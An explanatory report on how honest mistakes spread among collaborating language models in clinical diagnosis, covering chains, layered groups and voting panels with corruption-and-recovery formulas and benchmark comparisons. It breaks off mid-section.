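# How errors spread among collaborating language models in clinical decisions, and how to limit them

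## How language models are joined for clinical decisions, and what it means for an error to spread

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text sensibly. Given a patient's notes and a request for a diagnosis, it writes a diagnosis. Since 2023, researchers have been joining several models, or several copies of one model, to produce a single decision about a patient. Papers usually call the parts of such a group "agents". A plainer word is *member*, meaning one language model, or one role that a model plays, in the group.

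Members work together by exchanging text. A member that receives another's summary of a blood test has only that summary to go on unless the original figure is included. One member's mistake can therefore become the next member's premise and reach the final answer, even if every later member does its own job properly. A later member can also catch the mistake. Anyone who builds or judges such a system needs to know which happens more often, and when. This report covers unintentional mistakes; deliberate attacks on such groups are a separate field.

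Clinical work is already divided among people who take the history, order tests, read the results and make the diagnosis, and sometimes a second person checks. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, divide the work among models in the same way, so that developers can more easily find the part that failed and tune each part for its own job. Other developers ask several models the whole question, on the theory that models with different strengths make different mistakes. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, report that groups beat single models on a range of biomedical tasks, though these gains should be treated with some caution because the review gave priority to studies that reported them. They also warn of cascading errors, in which the group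 amplifies something that one model fabricated at the start.

### One patient and one wrong reading

Bedi and colleagues illustrate their system with a 27-year-old man whose abdominal pain began around the navel 18 hours ago and has moved to the lower right. He has no appetite and a temperature of 38.1 °C. Two blood markers of inflammation are high, with a white cell count of 15.2 thousand per microlitre and a C-reactive protein of 45 mg/L. A CT scan then shows a swollen appendix, and the diagnosis is acute appendicitis.

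Suppose instead that one member writes "normal" for the 15.2, and that the group has to name the most likely diagnosis before anyone orders the scan, so the blood results matter.

This error is realistic. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) gave three models from the Llama 2 family laboratory values with their reference ranges, and the models recognised between 24 and 77 per cent of the high values as high. A year later, the best of eight models tested by Bedi and colleagues labelled 85.4 per cent of values correctly, leaving about one in seven wrong. Those models are now old, and a model from late 2026 probably makes fewer errors on such a mechanical task. The error is still useful for tracing how mistakes spread, because anyone can check it.

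### Chain

In a *chain* each member works on the output of the one before it. The passing of one member's output to another as input is a *handoff*. The chain that Bedi and colleagues built at Stanford runs like this:

1. A gathering member reads the patient's history and asks for examinations, blood tests or scans, one kind at a time, until it declares itself done.
2. A separate retrieval model looks up the requested results in the patient's record and returns those and no others.
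3. An interpreting member receives the laboratory values and writes each one out again with a label: high, normal or low.
4. A diagnosing member reads the collected material and writes a ranked list of diagnoses.

Nobody votes. The last member's list is the group's answer.

In this chain the wrong reading enters at step 3, and the diagnosing member receives "white cells 15.2, normal". It may reject the label because 15.2 is not normal. It may accept the label and still rank appendicitis first, because the pain, the fever and the other blood marker are enough. Or it may accept the label and rank a stomach infection first. The diagnosing member can check the label only because the developers' instructions require the interpreting member to repeat the number with it.

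Chains grew out of what *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls role-playing frameworks, in which each model takes a fixed role and the group works through a task in sub-steps. *MDAgents* uses a medical chain only for the most complex cases. An initial assessment team writes a report, diagnostic teams add theirs, and a final review team closes the case. Later teams build on all the earlier reports, including any mistakes in them.

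### Layered group

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the *layered group*, which most papers call a mixture-of-agents. Every member of the first layer answers the question independently. Software then joins the answers into one text, the *concatenated outputs*, and attaches the original question. Every member of the second layer reads the whole text and writes a new answer. After the last full layer, a single model, the *aggregator*, reads that layer's answers and writes the final one. The term "aggregator" also covers any other model or rule that combines several members' outputs into one.

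In symbols, if $x_1$ is the original question and $A_{i,j}$ is member $j$ of layer $i$, then the next layer reads

$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} \left[A_{i,j}(x_i)\right] + x_1$$

where $\bigoplus$ stands for joining the $n$ answers under a fixed instruction and $+$ for attaching text. The instruction tells the reader to combine the responses into one better response and warns that some of them "may be biased or incorrect". The standard version used six openly available models in three layers.

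Because every layer receives $x_1$, each member can see the patient's actual white cell count. Suppose one of six first-layer members writes that a normal white cell count is evidence against appendicitis. All six second-layer members read that sentence alongside five other answers, which may contradict it. This gives far better protection than the chain does, but it also exposes six members to the error instead of one. If two of them repeat it, the aggregator sees the same claim twice and cannot tell that both copies come from one mistake, since it never reads the first layer's answers.

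Wang and colleagues found that a model tends to write better responses when it sees other models' responses, even if those are worse than what it could write alone. Their main evidence came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 judges which of two responses is preferable. This test does not measure whether a diagnosis is correct. Peng, Bao and Yuan (2025) argue in *MAC* that the effect can reverse in medicine, because models with too little medical training may state wrong answers with confidence, and a layered group passes all of those answers on. They offer this as a likely explanation for groups that did worse than single models, but they did not isolate it as a cause.

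### Panel debate

In a *panel debate*, models answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own, and then vote or have the answers summarised. Du and colleagues proposed the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and tested it on six reasoning and factual tasks, including one on chess moves.

Within months, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) described in *MedAgents* what they believe to be the first such group for medical questions. A model first picks the relevant specialties, usually five for the question and two for the answer options. It then plays each specialist in turn and writes an analysis. A "report assistant" condenses the analyses into one report. The specialists vote yes or no on the report, and any who vote no propose changes, which are used to revise it. The voting and revision repeat until all the specialists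 agree or five rounds have passed. Finally, a decision-maker reads the question, the options and the report, and picks an answer.

If the members vote on the diagnosis, one that labels the white cell count normal is outvoted by two that do not, unless its arguments change their answers first. Under the *MedAgents* rules, a single "no" reopens the report, so one member can get a wrong label corrected, but a member with the wrong label can just as easily get a correct report rewritten. The decision-maker does not see the individual analyses, so a dissenting view reaches it only if the report mentions it.

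All the specialists in *MedAgents* are also the same model (GPT-3.5 in some runs, GPT-4 in others) under different instructions. Telling the model to act as a surgeon does not give it training that the other specialists lack. If the model has a blind spot, several specialists are likely to share it and make *correlated errors*, which are mistakes by several members on the same cases. Voting is a poor way to remove these errors because the wrong answer may win the majority.

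Real systems combine these arrangements. In *MDAgents*, a moderator first grades each case as low, moderate or high in complexity. One model answers the easy cases alone, a panel discusses the moderate ones, and the chain of teams handles the hard ones. This grading can introduce an error. If the moderator mistakes the man's appendicitis for a simple stomach upset, only one model assesses him, with no second opinion.

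### Four outcomes at a handoff

We can compare any claim that a model can get right or wrong, such as the label on the white cell count or the diagnosis, before and after a handoff.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | right answer kept | right answer overturned |
| **Wrong before** | error corrected | error kept |

In a chain, "before" means what the previous member handed over. In a panel, it means the member's own answer before it read the others. In a layered group, a member receives several answers at once, and they may disagree, so the experimenter has to choose a convention, such as counting "before" as right if most of them were right.

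This table gives two rates. The *corruption rate* is the share of correct inputs that a stage turns into wrong outputs, and the *recovery rate* is the share of wrong inputs that it turns into correct outputs. Suppose 100 patients reach a checking member, 80 with the right diagnosis and 20 with a wrong one. The checker overturns 4 of the 80 and corrects 10 of the 20. Its corruption rate is 5 per cent, its recovery rate is 50 per cent, and accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent. The rise in accuracy does not show that four patients lost a correct diagnosis.

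An error can pass from one model to another without doing harm. For example, the diagnosing model may copy a label that wrongly says "normal" and still correctly rank appendicitis first. The error does harm when the model keeps the wrong label and, because of it, gets a diagnosis wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

Strong models also cause such cases, but less often. A *weak member* is one whose accuracy on the task at hand is well below the best member's. When Bedi and colleagues tested models individually, DeepSeek-R1 labelled laboratory values 13.5 points less accurately than GPT-4.1 but was slightly better at naming the disease. It would therefore be a weak member at step 3 of the chain but not at step 4.

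### The test sets, and what exams leave out

Most of the evidence on error spread comes from five collections of questions or cases:

- **MedQA**: 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with four or five options depending on the version. Strong models had nearly exhausted it by 2024.
- **NEJMQA**: official residency board exams in five core specialties, which Katz and Cohen (2023), in *NEJM Medical Board Residency Exams Question Answering Benchmark*, made available. Peng and colleagues use 655 of the questions, from Israel's 2022 exams; doctors need 65 per cent to pass.
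- **The health part of MMLU-Pro**: 818 questions with up to ten options, on subjects from anatomy to virology.
- **MedXpertQA**: 4,460 specialist-level questions, some with images, which Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, sifted from 37,543 by discarding what people or models found easy. They also had models reword the questions, to lower the chance that a tested model had already seen them.
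- **MIMIC-CDM**: the hospital records of 2,400 real emergency patients with acute abdominal pain, which Hager and colleagues assembled. Each patient had appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall).

Only the last of these resembles a clinician's working day. An exam question supplies all the necessary information at once and asks for one answer from a list, while a clinician has to decide what to find out, as Hager and colleagues point out. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned MedQA questions into conversations in which the model must question a simulated patient and order tests. A model's score on the original questions only weakly predicted its score in the conversations.

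The gap matters even more for the spread of errors than for accuracy. In an exam, every member can read the same complete case, so no member can forget to order the blood count, and any member can check a wrong label against the true figure. The list of options also keeps the group from settling on a diagnosis outside it. Exam results therefore probably understate how far errors spread in a working chain. MIMIC-CDM has a different limitation, because every patient in it has one of four diseases, so it cannot show whether a group recognises a patient who has none of them.

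### Clinical use in 2026

It is hard to establish how much hospitals use such groups on real patients. A scoping review from February 2026, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, found that many of the advanced platforms were still limited to research use. The obstacles it lists are connecting them to hospital record systems, computing cost and delay, and unsettled liability when a program contributes to a decision. The same month, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) reported in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* that systematic evaluation in healthcare was sparse. They tested two general-purpose systems and found modest gains in accuracy for more than ten times the text processing. In October, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, still called for prospective validation, which means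 testing on new patients as they arrive rather than on old records.

Companies are already introducing such systems. On 21 October 2026, Tairex introduced one in which AI members from different specialties review a complex case together and physicians weigh the findings. The firm counts 54 "AI doctors" in more than 20 specialties. According to EconoTimes' *Tairex Introduces AI System for Joint Review of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), Tairex had not announced when or where anyone would use the system.

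## Calculating how far an error is likely to travel

The quickest estimate comes from multiplying the accuracies of the stages. *Beyond Single Systems* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for radiology. If five members work in a chain and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the chain is right in $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ of cases and wrong for nearly one patient in four.

The arithmetic is correct, but real chains often violate its assumptions, which can make the results better or worse than calculated. A more realistic calculation needs only two more numbers per stage.

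### What the product rule assumes

The product rule holds if members make mistakes independently and no later member corrects an earlier one. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the no-correction condition formally for models under attack, but the same algebra applies to honest mistakes. If later members sometimes correct an error, the chain fails no more often than the rule predicts, so its success rate is at least 77 per cent.

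Independence matters less in a chain than one might expect. If no member corrects an earlier error, the chain's accuracy ranges from 75 per cent, when no two of the five members fail on the same patient, to 95 per cent, when all five fail on the same patients. Shared blind spots therefore make an uncorrected chain more accurate, although they make a vote less accurate.

The rule also assumes that a member is as accurate inside the chain as when tested alone, which can be badly wrong. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, ran four-stage chains on mathematics problems in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output. The model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0 per cent of 200 problems this way, compared with 55.5 per cent when every stage could also read the original problem and 79.5 per cent in a single call. Much of the loss came from stages that condensed the problem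 into a list of quantities and dropped the relationships between them. Such a stage can follow its instructions perfectly and still ruin the answer. A clinical equivalent would be a member that passes on "white cells high, temperature raised" but leaves out that the pain moved. The problem persists in the newer gemma-4-12B, which lost 37.0 points. Anyone multiplying accuracies should measure each stage on the text it will actually receive.

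### Adding corruption and recovery

Let $p$ be the chance that a stage's input is right, $c$ its corruption rate and $r$ its recovery rate. The output can be right in two ways: the input was right and the stage kept it, or the input was wrong and the stage corrected it. So the new accuracy is

$$p' = p(1-c) + (1-p)r$$

The product rule is the special case $r = 0$, in which no stage corrects a wrong input. Under this rule, if the patient record is correct and each of five stages corrupts 5 per cent of the correct inputs it receives, accuracy falls to 0.77. If each stage also corrects 40 per cent of the wrong inputs it receives, accuracy falls only to 0.89.

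Setting $p' = p$ gives the level at which a long chain of equal stages settles:

$$p^* = \frac{r}{r+c}$$

Each stage multiplies the gap between accuracy and this level by $1-c-r$. With $c = 0.05$ and $r = 0.40$, the level is 0.89 and each stage leaves 55 per cent of the gap, so the starting accuracy hardly matters after a few stages. With no recovery, the level is zero. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) reaches the same result by a slightly different route. In an endless chain with any positive failure rate, accuracy eventually falls to zero without verification, but it levels off above zero if verification has any positive catch rate.

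A stage therefore raises accuracy only if the incoming accuracy is below the stage's settling level. A checker with the rates above raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.84 but lowers it from 0.95 to 0.92. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses this as a break-even condition in which the recovery rate must be more than $p/(1-p)$ times the corruption rate. That ratio is 3 at 75 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent, so adding a checker becomes harder to justify as the models improve. At 95 per cent, a checker that overturns more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it corrects every wrong one.

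The formula has predicted real accuracies fairly well in the easiest setting, where one model keeps reconsidering the same question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight models and eight datasets. The predictions were close to the measured accuracies, which approached the calculated ceiling without passing it. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told models to "think again" about mathematics questions. Their predicted accuracy for the tenth answer was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

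The calculation is harder for a clinical chain, where different members do different jobs. In a small test of such a chain by Reitich, Llama 3.2 wrote worked solutions to arithmetic problems, a Mistral model read them and solved the same problems, and Qwen 2.5 checked the Mistral model's answers and could replace them. When Reitich used one pair of rates per step for all problems, the predicted final accuracy was off by 12 points on pairs of linear equations and by 11 on the most deeply nested sums. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced those errors to 2 and 6 points. The rates probably also differ between diseases, so rates measured mostly on appendicitis may predict poorly for pancreatitis.

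### Where in the chain a weak member does most damage

This example has a starting accuracy of 0.90 and three stages, two strong ($c = 0.05$, $r = 0.40$) and one weak ($c = 0.30$, $r = 0.10$). The numbers are invented, but the effect of the stages' order follows from the formula.

| Order | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak, strong, strong | 0.64 | 0.75 | **0.81** |
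| strong, weak, strong | 0.90 | 0.64 | **0.75** |
| strong, strong, weak | 0.90 | 0.89 | **0.64** |

Out of 1,000 patients, the weak member overturns about 270 right answers whether it comes first or last. Two strong members can still correct these errors if it comes first, but the errors go straight to the clinician if it comes last.

For two neighbouring stages, putting the weak one first rather than second changes the final accuracy by

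$$r_{\text{strong}}\,c_{\text{weak}} - r_{\text{weak}}\,c_{\text{strong}}$$

Here the difference is $0.40 \times 0.30 - 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.115$, whatever the starting accuracy. If neither stage recovers errors, the difference is zero, and the three-stage chain ends at $0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.70 = 0.57$ in every order. So the advantage of putting the weak member early comes entirely from later stages recovering errors.

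A member's $c$ and $r$ have to be measured, because they can't be inferred from its accuracy when it works alone. On 500 arithmetic problems, Reitich found that Llama 3.2 alone solved 83.8 per cent and Mistral alone solved 34.6 per cent. Llama solved 67.4 per cent after reading Mistral's solutions, and Mistral solved 85.2 per cent after reading Llama's. The result was therefore better with the weaker model last, the reverse of the invented example. To score that high, Mistral must have kept most of the right answers that Llama gave it, so a member that solves problems poorly alone can still have a low corruption rate (a later section covers how readily members give up right answers).

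### The case for a strong first member

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tests a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor works on the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight arrangements, on multiple-choice questions about logic, programming and general exam subjects. Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures begin with the planner, which suggests putting the strongest model first.

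The conclusion depends heavily on how Barrak assigns blame. Barrak blames the critic if it overturned a right answer, and the executor if it overturned one that the critic then failed to restore. The planner gets the blame for all other failures, which are the questions that all three members got wrong. Some of those questions were presumably too hard for all three, so a better plan might not have helped.

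Applying the same rule to the invented chain shows that first-stage errors can account for most of the remaining failures even when the weak member is in the best position. With the weak member first, which is the best of the three orders, 186 of 1,000 patients end up with a wrong answer. In 130 of those cases the answer was wrong at all three stages, so the rule would attribute 70 per cent of the failures to the first member. With the weak member last, failures nearly double to 365, but the rule would attribute only 16 per cent of them to the first member.

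Barrak's counts also show that the chains recovered from many early errors. On the exam questions (a set called AGIEval), GPT-4o as planner gave a wrong first answer in 213 of 526 cases. The final accuracies of the two chains it started, when they used a structured handoff, imply only 84 wrong final answers, so later members must have corrected at least 129 of the 213.

The best evidence on the effect of order is Barrak's comparison of the same three models run in one order and in reverse. Working alone, Gemini did best on all three sets of questions, and GPT-4o was well behind it. The percentages are final accuracies.

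| Questions | Simple handoff, Gemini last | Simple handoff, Gemini first | Structured handoff, Gemini last | Structured handoff, Gemini first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.2 | 71.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| General exams | 81.4 | 87.1 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Logic | 79.6 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 83.8 |

On the programming questions with a simple handoff, the chain was about as accurate as its last model working alone (99.2 per cent for Gemini, 69.3 for GPT-4o). A chain behaves this way when its last model ignores what it receives. That model's output is then equally likely to be right whether its input was right or wrong, so $c + r = 1$ and the earlier stages drop out of the formula. On the other questions, putting Gemini first was somewhat better.

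The strongest model should go last if the weaker ones tend to spoil right answers, but it can go first if they mostly leave right answers alone. A developer can find out which applies by measuring the share of wrong inputs that each model repairs and the share of right inputs that it spoils. Barrak's published repair and harm rates can't be used in the formula because they appear to be shares of all cases (Claude's repair rate as executor, for example, matches 79 of 789).

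### Voting

The calculation is different for a panel that votes, because it has no last member. The classical result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states for odd-sized groups choosing between two options. If the members are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

A weak member breaks the condition of equal accuracy. Take two members with accuracy $p$ and a third with accuracy $q$, all independent, voting on whether a patient has appendicitis. The majority is right if the first two are both right, which has probability $p^2$. It is also right if exactly one of them is right and the third agrees with that one, which has probability $2p(1-p)q$. Together:

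$$P = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q$$

Two members who settle disagreements by a coin toss are right with probability $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$, so adding a third helps only if its accuracy $q$ exceeds one half. With $p = 0.80$, a third member with accuracy 0.80 raises the group's accuracy to 0.896, one at 0.50 leaves it at 0.80, and one at 0.40 lowers it to 0.768.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member even when every member beats chance. If one member has an accuracy of 0.90 and the other two have 0.70, the vote has an accuracy of 0.868. The two weaker members would each need an accuracy of 0.75 for the vote to match the strongest member.

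#### Weighting the votes

Unequal members call for unequal votes. If both diagnoses are equally likely beforehand and errors are independent, a "yes" from a member with accuracy $p_i$ multiplies the odds of "yes" by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "no" divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so the best weight for each vote is

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

A member with an accuracy of 0.90 gets a weight of 2.20, and a member with an accuracy of 0.70 gets 0.85. Two members at 0.70 have a combined weight of 1.69, so they cannot outvote the one at 0.90, and the group keeps its accuracy of 0.90. A member at 0.50 gets a weight of zero. A member at 0.40 gets a negative weight, so its "yes" counts as mild evidence for "no". With these weights, the group whose accuracy fell to 0.768 under simple voting reaches 0.832.

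Negative weights are too unreliable for a clinical system unless they are estimated from a great deal of data, because a small change in the estimated accuracy can flip their sign. If the disease is rare or common, the sum must also include its prior log-odds. If a member misses disease and raises false alarms at different rates, its "yes" and its "no" need separate weights. For example, a member that detects 90 per cent of appendicitis cases but clears only 60 per cent of patients without it should get more than twice as much weight for a "no" (1.79) as for a "yes" (0.81).

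#### More than two possible answers

A longer list of possible answers makes a weak member less dangerous if its mistakes are scattered. Suppose there are five options, wrong answers are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, and the group settles a three-way split by picking one of the two better members' answers at random. When exactly one of the better members is right, the weak member does damage only by choosing the same wrong option as the other. It therefore helps whenever it is more accurate than pure guessing, so the accuracy threshold drops from one half to one fifth.

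| Accuracy of third member | Two options, simple majority | Two options, weighted | Five options, simple vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.920 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.860 |
| 0.40 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.840 |

With $K$ options and errors spread evenly across the wrong ones, the weight also changes, to $\log\left[(K-1)p_i/(1-p_i)\right]$, so a member with $p_i = 0.40$ on a five-option question has a positive weight of 0.98.

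Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly, though, because exam writers choose tempting wrong options and some wrong diagnoses are far more plausible than others. If every mistaken member picks the same wrong answer, the question effectively has two options and the threshold is back at one half.

#### Correlated errors

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives a formula for the majority accuracy of three voters who are each right with probability $p$ and whose errors have correlation $\rho$, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Majority accuracy falls steadily from $3p^2 - 2p^3$ to $p$ as the correlation rises. When each voter's accuracy is 0.80, the formula gives 0.896 at zero correlation, 0.851 at 0.2 and 0.816 at 0.5, so a correlation of 0.5 removes most of the benefit of voting. In the measured case, on trading signals, the correlation was 0.96 and the majority was right 59.9 per cent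 of the time, where independent voters would have reached 64.9 per cent.

Adding members to a group does not solve the problem of correlated votes. *Odds Law* (2026) derives an effective group size of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $n$ is the number of members and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. This size never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand members concentrate the vote about as well as ten independent ones. The resulting harm depends on how the shared influence affects hard cases. If it only adds noise, the majority in a large group still finds the truth, but more slowly. If it makes most members wrong about certain patients, those patients stay misdiagnosed however many members vote.

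Real panels of language models seem to share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models sorting text pairs into three classes were worth only about two independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and found that allowing for shared errors can change how many votes a group should require, especially when a false alarm and a miss do different amounts of harm. A missed appendicitis usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan, so a simple majority may be the wrong rule even when the individual models are good.

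For a group of three with two options, there is a way to avoid assuming anything about correlation. Let $p$ be the average accuracy of the first two members, $d$ the share of patients on whom they disagree, and $q_d$ the third member's accuracy on those patients alone. The first two are both right on $p - d/2$ of patients, and the third decides the rest of the disputed ones, so

$$P = p + d\left(q_d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

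This calculation is exact. A third member that scores 80 per cent overall but 40 per cent on the disputed patients makes the group worse. A few hundred recorded cases would be enough to detect this, but the member's overall score would not.

### Three models built from measurements

The formulas above treat a claim as either right or wrong. Three models from 2026 are meant to capture more of what happens at a handoff, and each predicts something different.

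In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) study a chain of four members that extracts figures from company filings, computes changes, writes a report and reviews it. Across 140 questions, they inserted 346 wrong numbers after the first stage. A wrong number starts as a raw fact, becomes part of a calculation, then part of a narrative, and finally a conclusion that the reviewer has approved. GPT-4o, judging the text without the source documents, flagged 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last. In a clinical chain, "white cells 15.2, normal" might become "no laboratory evidence of inflammation", which nobody can check without going back to the blood test. The recovery rate therefore probably falls along such a chain, so a calculation with a constant $r$ would be too optimistic.

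Singh and Pawar turn this into a four-state Markov model, in which the next step depends only on the error's current form. They placed an automatic number checker at each of the three handoffs, and it missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent of the errors respectively. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted survival of 10.6 per cent. The measured figure was 16.2 per cent, compared with 60.7 per cent without any checks. They attribute the gap between the predicted and measured figures to rounding and reformatted numbers. A simpler explanation is that the same errors got past all three checks. Together the checks caught 76.9 per cent of the errors, hardly more than the first one alone (75.4), so 23.1 per cent escaped them all, over twice what the product implies. Multiplying the rates assumes that the checks miss errors independently, and that assumption fails again here. The miss rates also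 come from a checker that had the correct figures to compare against, so they are weak evidence of how well the members themselves resist errors.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure how much a text changes instead of whether an answer is right. Their model, REPA, compares two runs of the same question, one clean and one with an inserted error. Another language model scores, from 0 to 1, how far each member's input and output differ between the runs, separately for factual errors, fabrications, departures from the source and irrelevance. REPA then fits two tables of coefficients for each member:

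$$x^{\text{in}} = A f, \qquad x^{\text{out}} = M x^{\text{in}}$$

Here $f$ contains the changes in everything the member receives, $A$ describes how these combine into a change in its input, and $M$ describes how strongly its output responds. We can predict the change in the final answer by applying the tables in the order the members run. About 100 measurements per member gave reasonably stable estimates.

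On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, REPA predicted how test conditions would rank by how strongly the final answer responded to an inserted error. For three Qwen models, the rank correlation with the measured order was 0.83 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a direct fit from inserted error to final change. REPA predicted the size of the change only slightly better than the direct fit, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten sets of questions, none of them clinical, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA can help a developer compare arrangements, but it does not give the probability of a wrong diagnosis.

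One result from the same experiments matters more for clinical design than the model does. An error in text that all members read lowered the accuracy of the six group arrangements by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the language model, while an error given to only one member lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. A mistake in the patient summary that everyone reads is therefore far more dangerous than one member's slip, and a vote among the members can't be relied on to remove it.

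The third model, IE-Prop, is the only one of the three with a medical test. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, designed it to estimate, after a run has finished, how likely each member's answer is to be wrong. For every message it learns two effects on the receiver's risk, one for the case that the sender was right and one for the case that the sender was wrong. Since nobody knows which case applies, it mixes them according to the sender's own estimated risk $\hat r_s$:

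$$\hat r = \sigma\left(b + \sum_{s}\left[(1-\hat r_s)\,\delta_s^{\text{right}} + \hat r_s\,\delta_s^{\text{wrong}}\right]\right)$$

The term $b$ reflects signs of uncertainty in the receiver's own answer, the sum runs over the receiver's senders, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. In effect, IE-Prop estimates a corruption rate and a recovery rate for each exchange. A negative $\delta^{\text{wrong}}$ suggests that the receiver detected the sender's mistake.

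Ganguly and colleagues tested the method on groups of four small Qwen3 models. They measured how often a wrong final answer got a higher risk score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. On MedQA, this rate was 0.49 to 0.53 with the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 0.69 to 0.79 with the largest (4 billion). An older method, in which a sender's risk can only add to the receiver's, did slightly better in some of the 4-billion-parameter tests. In chains, carrying the risk forward from stage to stage raised the rate by 0.024 on average across three datasets, and by 0.040 on MedQA with the largest model.

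Scores of this kind are useful for picking out runs to review, but too weak to justify accepting a diagnosis without review. IE-Prop also needs the finished answers and labelled runs to learn from, so a developer cannot use it to decide in advance which design to build. The simple corruption and recovery rates are better for that decision, provided the developer measures them on the intended members, in the intended order, and separately for each kind of patient.

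## Choosing members and comparing the group with its best one

A group of models costs several times as much to run as a single model, so it should outperform its best member. Evaluators can check this by running each member alone and the group together on the same set of recorded cases, then comparing the group's score with that of the highest-scoring member.

A group's gain looks much larger when the group is compared with its members' average than with its best member. Peng and colleagues report a six-member group that answered 69.9 per cent of the NEJMQA board questions correctly. Its members averaged 60.3 per cent alone, almost ten points lower. But the best of them, QwQ 32B, reached 65.2 per cent, so a hospital that already ran QwQ would gain less than five points.

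It helps to compare the group with its best member case by case. Let $g$ be the number of cases that only the group gets right, and $l$ the number that only the best member gets right. Over $n$ cases, the group changes accuracy by $(g-l)/n$. If the two were equally good, $g-l$ would typically differ from zero by about $\sqrt{g+l}$ through chance alone. Suppose that $g=24$ and $l=16$ among 400 patients. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but the difference of 8 cases is close to the 6.3 that chance typically produces. It would have to be around 13 to be convincing. The 16 cases that only the best member got right are worth reviewing even if the difference is due to chance, because one model alone would have diagnosed them correctly.

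Luck and extra model calls can both distort this test. The highest scorer among many candidates was probably partly lucky, so a developer should pick it on one half of the cases and run the comparison on the other half. Extra calls can raise even a single model's accuracy, so a group that makes a dozen calls per patient should also be compared with its best member making a dozen calls.

### A layered group that scored below its best member

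Peng and colleagues ran most of this comparison while testing their method, Masked Agent Collaboration, which they published in July 2025 and revised in February 2026. They tested 15 open models alone on three sets of exam questions, with three runs each, and also tested a standard layered group.

They say only that the group consists of open models with 70 to 141 billion parameters. Exactly six of their 15 models fall in that range, and Wang and colleagues used the same six when they introduced the layered group, so these are almost certainly the members. All six date from the first half of 2024. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

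| | NEJMQA | MedQA | MMLU-Pro health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| WizardLM 8x22B | 56.4 | 70.0 | 60.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 55.9 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 53.9 | 58.4 | 45.4 |
| DBRX 132B | 47.7 | 51.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 41.2 | 29.5 | 15.3 |
| *Average of the six* | *52.7* | *56.9* | *48.5* |
| **Layered group** | **47.3** | **57.1** | **65.3** |

The group never beat Llama 3. It scored about 14 points lower on both NEJMQA and MedQA, and less than one point lower on the health questions, where it scored nearly 17 points above its members' average.

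The group's scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6.1 points on NEJMQA, 2.1 on MedQA and 7.3 on the health questions. Its shortfall against Llama 3 is therefore clear on MedQA and probably real on NEJMQA, but the results on the health questions do not distinguish the two. In a later experiment on their method's components, Peng and colleagues give a different NEJMQA score for the layered baseline, 54.4 per cent, which is still well below Llama 3's.

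### Are weak members to blame?

Peng and colleagues blame members with too little medical training, and Qwen1.5 72B looks like an obvious culprit.

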